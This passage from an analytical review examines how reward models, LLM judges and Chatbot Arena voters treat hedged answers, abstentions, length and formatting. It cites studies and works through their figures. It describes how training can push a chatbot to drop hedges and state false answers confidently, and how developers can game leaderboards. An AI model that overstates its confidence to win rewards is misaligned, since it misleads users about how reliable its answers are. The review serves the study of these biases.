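The figure of 30% is much less secure. Xing calls it a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis of uncertainty in training data. But that analysis covers only base models and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It doesn't estimate how many of a chatbot's queries concern such facts, and many people use chatbots for other tasks, such as drafting text or writing code. A chatbot can also search the web for a fact it hasn't learned. And the share of abstentions depends on the confidence threshold the company chooses.

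*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI assistant in regular use that draws on more than 4,000 World Bank reports to answer questions. If the reports don't support an answer, it replies "I don't know", gives a brief reason and suggests how to rephrase the question. Over five months, 2,259 people in 116 countries registered. The researchers interviewed 20 users and report that abstentions helped people understand what the tool covered and when to trust it. They also estimate that sustained use was associated with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved per week.

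This shows that some professionals accept abstentions in a specialist tool, but it's weak evidence that they keep using it. The registered users sent 3,797 queries, an average of fewer than two each. The study didn't test a version of the assistant that guessed, so it can't show whether abstentions caused the low use. General chatbots also differ from this tool because their users can easily switch to a competitor that always answers.

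A company might lose fewer users by hedging than by abstaining, since a hedged reply still contains an answer. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest a trade-off in how the hedge is worded. "I'm not sure, but…" improved people's decisions but made them less willing to use the system. An impersonal version did not reduce their willingness to use it, but did not clearly improve their decisions either.

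To find out whether people would leave, a company could give a random sample of its users a more cautious version and count how many were still using it months later. None of these studies did that. If Xing is right, developers have a commercial reason to let models guess, regardless of how benchmarks score guessing, so changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive.

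## Whether reward models and model judges penalise hedging

Users can keep using a cautious chatbot and still discourage it from hedging by voting against hedged answers. If the developer trains a reward model on those votes, the reward model can learn to score hedged answers lower, which can train the chatbot to hedge less. Replacing human voters with a model judge may have the same effect if the judge is biased against hedging.

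### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose people compare replies that differ only in a hedge and pick the plain one 53% of the time, which is about the rate at which annotators rejected hedged texts in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues searched. The usual training loss for reward models is then lowest when plain replies score log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, higher than hedged ones. A reward model with this gap accurately reflects the votes.

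Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the preference, because it pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest. If the anchor to the chatbot's original behaviour has strength β and training continues until nothing more can be gained, the ratio of plain to hedged replies becomes

new ratio = original ratio × e^(score gap/β)

If the chatbot hedged half of its replies before training and β is 0.05, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the ratio of unhedged to hedged replies by e^2.4, or about 11. The trained chatbot then hedges only 8% of its replies, although the voters were almost evenly split. GRPO can cancel the size of a gap, as it can the size of an error penalty. If the replies in a group differ only in the hedge, a gap of 0.12 then has the same effect as a gap of 5.

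### Five reward models and one hedge

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models give lower scores to hedged answers. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The other two were a model from the research institute AllenAI and DeBERTa, a model from 2023.

The researchers took questions from four sets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They wrote each answer in two ways: "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." An unbiased reward model that is capable at the task, they argue, should score the four possible replies in this order:

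right ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

The first two columns of figures below are simple averages of the published results for the four sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
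| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

On average, all five models scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which favoured the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

Fein and colleagues write that accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge, but their detailed results show that the drop is in percentage points. The figures imply that average accuracy fell from about 66% to 44%, a relative drop of about a third. That is below the 50% expected from guessing between the hedged right answer and the plain wrong one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly, but it was about 50% even without hedges, so the small drop isn't evidence that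 it treats hedged answers fairly.

The penalty also hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. When Skywork's Llama model did, it scored the unhedged right answer above the hedged one on 93% to 100% of questions, depending on the set. When it ranked them wrongly, the range was 87% to 100%.

### Taking the hedge out of the score

A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. For any new reply with representation h, they then remove the part that lies along p:

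corrected h = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the representation h's entire component along the direction p. If the score is a weighted sum of the representation, with weights w, the correction changes it by −α(p·h)(w·p). When hedging lowers the score, w·p is negative, so the correction raises the score of hedged replies. The correction needs a few hundred example questions from each set and no retraining.

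The correction removed nearly all of the average penalty. Hedging the right answer now changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points. Hedged wrong answers beat plain wrong ones 46% to 70% of the time, which is far below the ideal of 100% but shows that the models no longer strongly penalised hedging.

The effect of a hedge now depended on the question. On MMLU, Skywork's Llama model favoured the unhedged correct answer over the hedged one on 65% of the questions it had ranked correctly, and on 34% of those it had ranked wrongly. A sensible grader would do roughly the same, penalising doubt about answers it can confirm.

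Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which uses more varied replies, stayed at 70.1%. The correction changed which reply won in 257 of its cases, and GPT-5.1 rated the new winners as more uncertain than the old ones (3.29 versus 2.40 on a ten-point scale). The correction therefore had some effect beyond one-line answers, though the ratings don't show that the more uncertain replies were better.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right and wrong answers and checked whether the reward model favoured high confidence for the right ones. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama model. At half strength, the correction left the Llama model's correlation unchanged, so a developer would have to tune the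 correction for each reward model.

### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers of reward models have tried to remove an older bias towards long replies, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to mathematics problems (184 words on average) with concise right answers (171 words) and padded right answers (477 words). The table shows how often each kind of right answer scored higher than the wrong one.

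| Reward model | Concise right answer | Long right answer | Long right answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa rewards length, while the four newer models penalise it when the extra words add little. This could affect hedged replies, because a reply that explains what is uncertain and how to check it is longer than a bare guess. A reward model that penalises both hedging and length might mark such a reply down twice.

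Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) reports that a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened replies as intended but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth also proves that a successful correction and a harmful one can look identical on a fixed set of replies, because training changes the replies the reward model scores. Fein and colleagues tested their hedging correction only on fixed replies, so how a chatbot trained with it would behave is uncertain.

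### High stated confidence earns a higher score

A reward model can also favour confidence stated as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of better and worse replies from the original RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9". High scores were chosen at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, so they carried no information about quality. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

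| Model used for scoring | Better reply wins, no confidence stated | Better reply: high confidence beats low | Worse reply: high confidence beats low | Worse reply with high confidence beats better reply with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

It is reasonable for a reward model to favour high confidence on the better reply, but the two ordinary reward models also nearly always scored high confidence above low on the worse reply, which shows a bias. With confidence numbers added, ArmoRM preferred the worse reply 59% of the time, compared with 8% without them. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2, a chatbot whose own word probabilities can serve as a reward.

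Leng and colleagues propose two corrections to PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of each reply with high and low confidence, using this loss:

loss = −log σ(better, high − better, low) − log σ(worse, low − worse, high)

Each term inside the brackets is a difference between two scores. The loss is small when high confidence raises the score of the better reply and lowers that of the worse one. After this training, the Llama reward model favoured high confidence on 38% of worse replies, down from 94%. It still picked the better reply 82% of the time when the replies didn't state a confidence level.

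PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It deletes the confidence line, scores the remaining reply (r), and compares that score with a running average of recent scores (m):

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 2. A reply that scores 3 receives a reward of 3.8 at 90% confidence and 2.4 at 20%, while a reply that scores 1 receives 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%.

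This formula isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in s, so a chatbot does best to state 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average. Both methods also treat the preferred or higher-scoring reply as the one that deserves confidence without checking whether it is true, so a convincing falsehood could still earn a reward for certainty.

The table gives simple averages over six question sets for models that reasoned before answering.

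| Training | Llama 3 8B: calibration error | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Mistral 7B: calibration error | Mistral 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 58% | 0.34 | 62% |
| Standard PPO | 0.30 | 64% | 0.34 | 63% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.35 | 64% | 0.33 | 64% |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 66% | 0.27 | 63% |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 66% | 0.30 | 64% |

Comparing PPO-M to PPO with confidence prompts is the fairest test of the reward model, because both used the same prompts and only the reward model differed. Correcting the reward model cut the calibration error by 0.09 for Llama and 0.06 for Mistral, which is good evidence that a reward model's bias affects the chatbot. Standard PPO didn't make calibration worse on these averages, although Leng and colleagues say it did. Accuracy rose, which can offset an increase in confidence.

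The corrected chatbots' confidence scores were not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Compared with standard PPO, PPO-M raised the average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.60 for Mistral and left it at about 0.57 for Llama. Most of the improvement in Llama therefore came from lower stated confidence overall. General ability changed little. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, Llama scored 8.00 with standard PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

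### Model judges with the answer in front of them

In a benchmark that relies on a model judge, such as WildBench, the judge's bias against hedging can lower a cautious model's score even when the judge is not used to train models.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested five judges on two tasks in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*. In the first, the judge marked a reply to a question correct or incorrect, given the reference answer. In the second, it had to choose the correct one of two replies to an instruction. The researchers had GPT-4o add common hedges or strengtheners to the replies, and people checked the results. The table's first two columns of figures cover GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct.

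| Judge | Right answer marked correct: plain | Right answer marked correct: hedged | Right reply chosen: both plain | Right reply chosen: only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

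Every judge chose the correct reply less often when only that reply was hedged. When grading single answers, the judges accepted fewer of the hedged ones, except for GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted slightly more. Strengtheners such as "very confidently" also tended to lower scores, but by less, so most judges scored plain statements highest.

Some of the lost marks may reflect a disagreement about what counts as an answer. One hedge in the test was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but…", followed by a name. A judge could reasonably read that as an abstention, and the judge had only two grades to choose from. AA-Omniscience's graders treat a similar reply as not attempted.

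People did better at this task. Nine annotators, in three groups, marked 100 answers each and were right 87.3% of the time on both plain and strengthened answers, and 87.0% on hedged ones. They also had the reference answers, though, so the result doesn't show that voters without them would treat hedged answers as fairly.

Lee and colleagues then had Llama 3 70B compare replies by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model hedged, and 22.8% when only GPT-4o hedged. A change this large could reverse a ranking, but it overstates the bias, because when both replies were right, the judge had a good reason to choose the one without needless doubt.

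### Whether current judges are better

The five judges are old, and later work tests them or their successors mainly on other biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) compared several generations of judges on twelve tests, using cues such as the replies' order and emotional tone. Beyond what chance would produce, the cues changed 14.0% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for GPT-4o, and 9.7% for the median of five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. Newer judges are therefore not clearly harder to sway in general, so it is risky to assume that the bias against hedges has gone.

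Confident wording still influences judges in at least one setting. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted notes about whether the work under review had failed or succeeded. A note with "definitely" moved the verdict more than one with "might". But the notes were claims about the verdict, so this result doesn't show how judges treat hedges in the replies.

A model judge can also exaggerate a weak human preference. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed two people 30 pairs of replies with the same content, one formatted with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and one in plain prose. The people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges also differed on length, with Llama 3.3 70B favouring padded replies and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favouring concise ones. If judges differ as much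 on hedging, a cautious model's score will depend on which judge the benchmark uses.

None of these studies repeats Lee and colleagues' experiment with current judges, so the only direct evidence that judges penalise hedges is for models from 2023 and 2024. The evidence for current judges is indirect.

### When a hedge deserves a lower score

A hedge on an easy question is a fault. Someone who asks how many milliseconds there are in 5 seconds gains nothing from a correct answer followed by "but I'm not completely certain". Let a be the harm that a hedge does to a right answer, and b the good it does to a wrong one by warning the user. A grader that gives the answer a probability p of being right should favour the hedged version when

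(1 − p)b > pa, or p < b/(a + b)

If a and b are equal, the threshold is 50%. A grader that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will therefore favour the plain version even if it has no bias against hedging.

That can't explain most of what Fein and colleagues found. Two different answers to the same question can't both be right, so a reward model that ranks the right answer higher should give the wrong one less than a 50% chance of being right. Skywork's Llama model ranked the right answer higher on about 73% of questions. If a equals b, it should have favoured the hedged wrong answer at least that often, but it did so on only 5%. This looks like a bias unless hedging a right answer does far more harm than hedging a wrong one does good.

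It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary chatbot replies, because Fein and colleagues tested one fixed phrase in front of one-line answers, and Lee and colleagues added up to 20 different hedges without regard to how doubtful the answer was. In real replies, hedged answers are wrong more often, so a reward model that scores them lower may have learned a useful sign of error. That sign stops being useful in training, because the chatbot can raise its score by deleting the hedge and keeping the false answer.

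A more realistic test would use long replies and estimate the chance that each doubtful claim is right, for instance from how often the model gets it right over many attempts. Researchers would then make two versions of each reply, equal in length and differing only in whether one doubtful claim is hedged. A fair grader should favour the plain version when the claim is 95% likely to be right and the hedged version when it is 20% likely. Favouring the plain version in both cases would show a bias against hedging. Experts who had checked the facts could judge the same pairs, to separate a dislike of hedging from a dislike of clumsy wording.

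The researchers would have to choose the hedges themselves, because models don't use theirs consistently. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's phrases by how confident the model was when it used them, then compared the rankings across question sets. For Qwen3-32B the correlation was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when they left out sentences with no hedge. The model distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences fairly reliably, but it didn't reliably distinguish one hedge from another.

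Even after finding a bias in a reward model, researchers would have to train two copies of a chatbot to learn how many falsehoods the bias causes. They would train one with the original reward model and the other with a corrected version, then count the unhedged errors in each. Leng and colleagues came closest to this, but they measured confidence scores that the chatbot gave on request, which few users ask for.

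## Length and style bias in Chatbot Arena

Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena (formerly LMSYS and LMArena), counts more than 82 million votes, including votes on images, video and code. Several analyses of the text votes show that longer and more heavily formatted replies win more often. The votes have so far provided much less evidence on whether voters also penalize replies that express doubt.

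### From votes to a ranking

Raw win rates would make a poor ranking, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a strength ξ and assumes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

The gap between two models' strengths is the logarithm of the odds that the stronger model wins. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

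The early votes that Chiang and colleagues published show how this works. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its battles with an older GPT-4, which is odds of 0.68/0.32, or 2.13. The older GPT-4 won 59% of its battles with Claude 2.1, which is odds of 1.44. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat Claude 2.1 with odds of about 3.06, or 75% of the time. It actually won 76%. (The real calculation fits all the pairs at once.)

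Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. GPT-4 Turbo leads the older GPT-4 by about 131 points.

A model's rank in Chatbot Arena is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so ties are common.

A model's Chatbot Arena score doesn't depend on why people voted for it, so a vote for a more accurate reply raises the score as much as a vote for a better-looking one.

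### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024. It adds four terms to the regression:

log odds that A wins = (ξ_A − ξ_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z values compare the two replies on length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and on their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each starts as a relative difference:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

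A reply of 500 tokens against one of 520 gets a value of −0.02, while one of 20 tokens against one of 40 gets −0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but a reader would notice it only in the second. LMSYS then normalises these values, which usually means dividing by the standard deviation so that the features share a scale.

The γ coefficients measure how much each feature affects the vote. The coefficient for length was 0.249. If length is measured in standard deviations, a reply that is one standard deviation longer has 1.28 (e^0.249) times the odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, that reply would win 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) were much smaller.

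When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer replies tend to have more lists, so this coefficient included some of the effect of length. The same can happen with any feature that the regression omits.

The 2024 rankings changed a good deal once LMSYS controlled for both length and formatting. "Hard prompts" is a category of more demanding requests.

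| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its tables show a gain of one place on hard prompts and none overall. The clearest change is that the two small models fell. They had ranked level with or close to much larger models, and their style explains a good part of that.

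### Tone, emojis and Llama 4 Maverick

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis in each reply and the reply's tone as features. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The odds in the table are for one unit of each feature.

| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 | Odds multiplied by, 2025 |
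|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 1.27 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 1.03 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 1.02 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 1.01 |
| Emojis | – | −0.0039 | 1.00 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.0285 | 1.03 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.0146 | 1.01 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.0258 | 0.97 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.0428 | 0.96 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.0034 | 1.00 |

Length still mattered far more than any other factor. In raw votes, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't adjust for which model wrote the reply or how long it was. The coefficients, which adjust for both, are small.

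With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama case matters because Meta released a different version to the public, so anyone who chose the public model because of the experimental one's score would have been misled. In a sample ranking on the PyPI page for *Arena-Rank*, Arena's ranking software, the experimental version scores 1067, about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1061. When the data company Scale AI ranked 13 models by its own users' votes in September 2025, the public version came last before any adjustment for style, and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash came fifth. The two rankings used different voters and model versions, so style may not explain the whole gap.

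Developers can also test several versions on the site before a release. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the resulting boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. That estimate is for the boost from luck, which comes from publishing the best of many noisy scores. A developer who uses the tests to find the style voters like best gains an advantage that new votes won't remove.

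### The same bias on other leaderboards

Users of Scale AI's ranking also favor longer replies, as Chatbot Arena's visitors do. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users mid-conversation to compare a reply from their current model with one from an unnamed rival. Replies 2,000 tokens shorter than the rival's won 20% of the time, and replies 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

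Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time when it ranks models. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, mostly because of its long replies, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, because its replies often had no markdown. Users also preferred replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests users may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought.

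Model judges have the same bias, often more strongly. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

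Their correction predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the reply, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. This narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that another model's corrected score still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length its prompt requested.

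The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which is good evidence that the judge had overvalued length compared with human voters. But LMSYS hadn't yet introduced style control, so the Arena ranking still reflected the voters' own preference for length, and a judge could match it closely and still share that bias.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares people's preferences with GPT-4's by counting patterns in the winning and losing replies from about 50,000 Arena votes and from GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval.

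| Pattern | Arena voters: winning replies | Arena voters: losing replies | GPT-4: winning replies | GPT-4: losing replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |

These counts don't adjust for quality, and better models may format more. So Zhang and colleagues also took replies that contained a pattern, removed only the pattern, and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the two versions. It picked the original 89.5% of the time when the pattern was bold text and 76% of the time when it was a list. They didn't run this test on people, but they report that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, which agrees with the near-zero emoji coefficient from Arena.

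Reward models easily pick up such preferences in training. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

### Longer replies may simply be better

Length control treats extra length as a matter of style. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that much of it is content. They divide a reply's appeal into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the reply. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the instruction.

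When GPT-4 wrote concise, ordinary and detailed replies to the same instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the detailed ones most and the concise ones least. But repeating a reply three times, which added length without information, pushed its win rate below 50%. Long replies full of loosely related details also did badly. The judge was evidently not rewarding length alone. If human voters are similar, controlling for length removes credit that a model earned by being informative.

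I would expect this objection to hold for a request such as planning a holiday, where more detail usually helps.

It is weaker for factual questions, because entropy doesn't depend on truth. An invented date adds as much "information" as a real one, and only a judge who spots the mistake will mark the reply down. Hu and colleagues also mainly used GPT-4 as the judge, so their results may not hold for human judges.

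To reduce length bias, AdapAlpaca compares each reply with a reference reply of similar length. This avoids estimating the effect of length, but it requires several reference replies for every instruction. It would be hard to use in Chatbot Arena because visitors write their own prompts.

Scale AI's control for loading time raises the same problem. Versions of Claude that reason before replying are slower, and they beat the faster versions on difficult prompts. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. The control may have removed some of the credit it had earned for better answers.

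In a personal blog post, Andy Liu (2026) tried to separate quality from style using about 98,000 Arena votes. He predicted the winner from 11 features of the text, such as word count and bold text, ignoring what the replies said. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.656. When the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the AUROC fell to 0.585 and the coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent effect of length therefore came from stronger models writing more. Liu concludes that the top of the leaderboard has become a beauty pageant, but an AUROC of 0.585 is too low to support that conclusion.

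Arena's regression controls for each model's overall strength, but not for differences in quality between replies from the same model. A model may write more when it knows more about a subject, and then length and quality rise together. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where a worked explanation makes a reply both longer and better. Votes alone therefore can't establish how much of the length coefficient is bias.

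### A taste for length is not a dislike of doubt

None of this shows that Arena voters penalise uncertainty. Hedging adds words, so a preference for longer replies could even help a hedged one. "I think it was Wout Weghorst, but I am not sure" is longer than the name alone. The same preference would hurt a short "I don't know". The affirmative tone that Zhang and colleagues counted doesn't measure confidence, since a cheerful reply can still express doubt.

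The published lists of style features, from 2024 and 2025, contain no term for hedging or abstention, although LMSYS mentioned common words associated with refusal as a possible feature in its 2024 post. Arena's *FAQ* says the site still uses Bradley-Terry ratings with style control in 2026, but Arena may have added features since 2025.

Style control may still soften the penalty for abstaining, because it adjusts for length. A 10-token "I don't know" compared with a 200-token answer has a relative length difference of −0.90. If one standard deviation were 0.3 (an invented value), that would be about three standard deviations, and the regression would predict that the short reply wins only 32% of the time between equal models. A predicted loss lowers a model's score less than a surprising one. Dubois and colleagues worried that a developer could exploit this by cutting off replies that are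 going badly, so that the losses would be attributed to length. They weakened their length correction slightly to prevent this. Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, which also limits such manipulation.

Adding a term for abstention would probably correct for too much, because whether a model abstains at the right times is part of its quality, unlike its use of bold text. The term would adjust scores as if all models abstained equally often, so a model that declined every difficult question would drop little in the ranking.

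### How replies that decline do in the votes

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, comes closest to measuring the penalty. He sorted both replies in each of 49,938 single-question Arena battles into five kinds. An "ethical" refusal is a safety refusal. A "technical" refusal is based on the model's own limits, such as having no access to the current gold price. A reply with a disclaimer states an ethical or technical reservation but still attempts the task. The last column gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, after adjusting for the two models, the lengths of the replies and their similarity to the prompt.

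| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Adjusted change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | −9.8 |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | −21.4 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | −7.3 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | −37.5 |

Voters disliked safety refusals most. These refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as harmful and 7% when it hadn't, but 70% of them were responses to unflagged prompts.

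Technical refusals also did badly, winning only 13% of the time against normal replies, and longer ones didn't do significantly better. This category mixes abstentions like "I don't know who won that prize" with statements of inability like "I can't browse the internet". Pasch also didn't check whether the competing replies were right. If most of them were, voters had good reason to prefer them, and the low win rate doesn't show how honest abstentions do against false answers.

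Technical disclaimers are the closest thing to hedges. Pasch's example is a reply that gives a football team's likely line-up with a disclaimer that the prediction isn't certain. The drop of about 10 points for such replies is larger than any of the style coefficients for formatting, though these replies may also be worse answers.

The effect on a model's rating depends on how often it declines. Technical refusals lowered the win rate by 21.4 percentage points and raised the loss rate by 16.2. If a tie counts as half a win, a model that gave such replies to a tenth of all prompts would lose about 1.9 percentage points from its average result, or roughly 13 rating points. Making replies one standard deviation longer adds about 43 rating points. On these figures, a developer trying to climb the leaderboard would gain more from longer replies than from fewer admissions of ignorance. However,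 the votes are on replies from older models, and it is unknown how often a model has reason to abstain.

### A test that the released votes would allow

Arena has published enough to answer the question better. The data Liu used contain both replies and the vote, and Arena has released the program that calculates its rankings. Liu included a hedging score among his 11 features, but his post doesn't report its coefficient, which would be hard to interpret without knowing which answers were right.

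A researcher could start with the prompts that ask for a checkable fact and sort the replies into plain right answers, hedged right answers, plain wrong answers, hedged wrong answers and abstentions. Safety refusals and complaints about missing internet access would need separate labels. The grader, whether a person or a model with the correct answer, shouldn't see the votes.

The next step is to add these labels to Arena's regression, with the plain wrong answer as the baseline. A negative coefficient for abstention would mean that voters prefer a plain wrong answer to "I don't know". If the coefficient were −0.85, for instance, an abstention would win 30% of the time against a wrong answer from an equally strong model. The formula for the illustrative voter gives an error penalty of 2d − 1, where d is the share of such votes that the abstention wins. In this example the penalty would be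 −0.4, so a wrong answer would earn points. The coefficient for hedged wrong answers would likewise show whether a warning helps or hurts. Running the regression both with and without the length term would be sensible, because abstentions are so short.

The main difficulty is getting enough useful votes. Detecting a 53 to 47 split with 80% reliability takes about 2,200 votes that aren't ties. If newer models decline as often as those in Pasch's data, 98,000 battles would include about 6,300 technical refusals, but few of those would be true abstentions paired with a confident wrong answer. With 400 such votes, the smallest detectable split would be about 57 to 43. That would be enough to find a strong penalty for abstaining but could miss a mild penalty for hedging.

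Even then, hedged and plain replies would differ in other ways. Arena could avoid that problem by running an experiment that shows some visitors a reply with its hedge and others the same reply without it. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials on length and markdown, and a trial on hedges would need little more than an extra sentence in the reply.

Whether voters dislike hedges has mattered more since July 2026, when Arena began ranking models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Any such dislike could carry over into those rankings. In October, Arena added an index that measures, among other things, false attribution and deceptive claims of having completed a task. The index covers AI agents, so it doesn't reward a chatbot for admitting that it doesn't know a fact.
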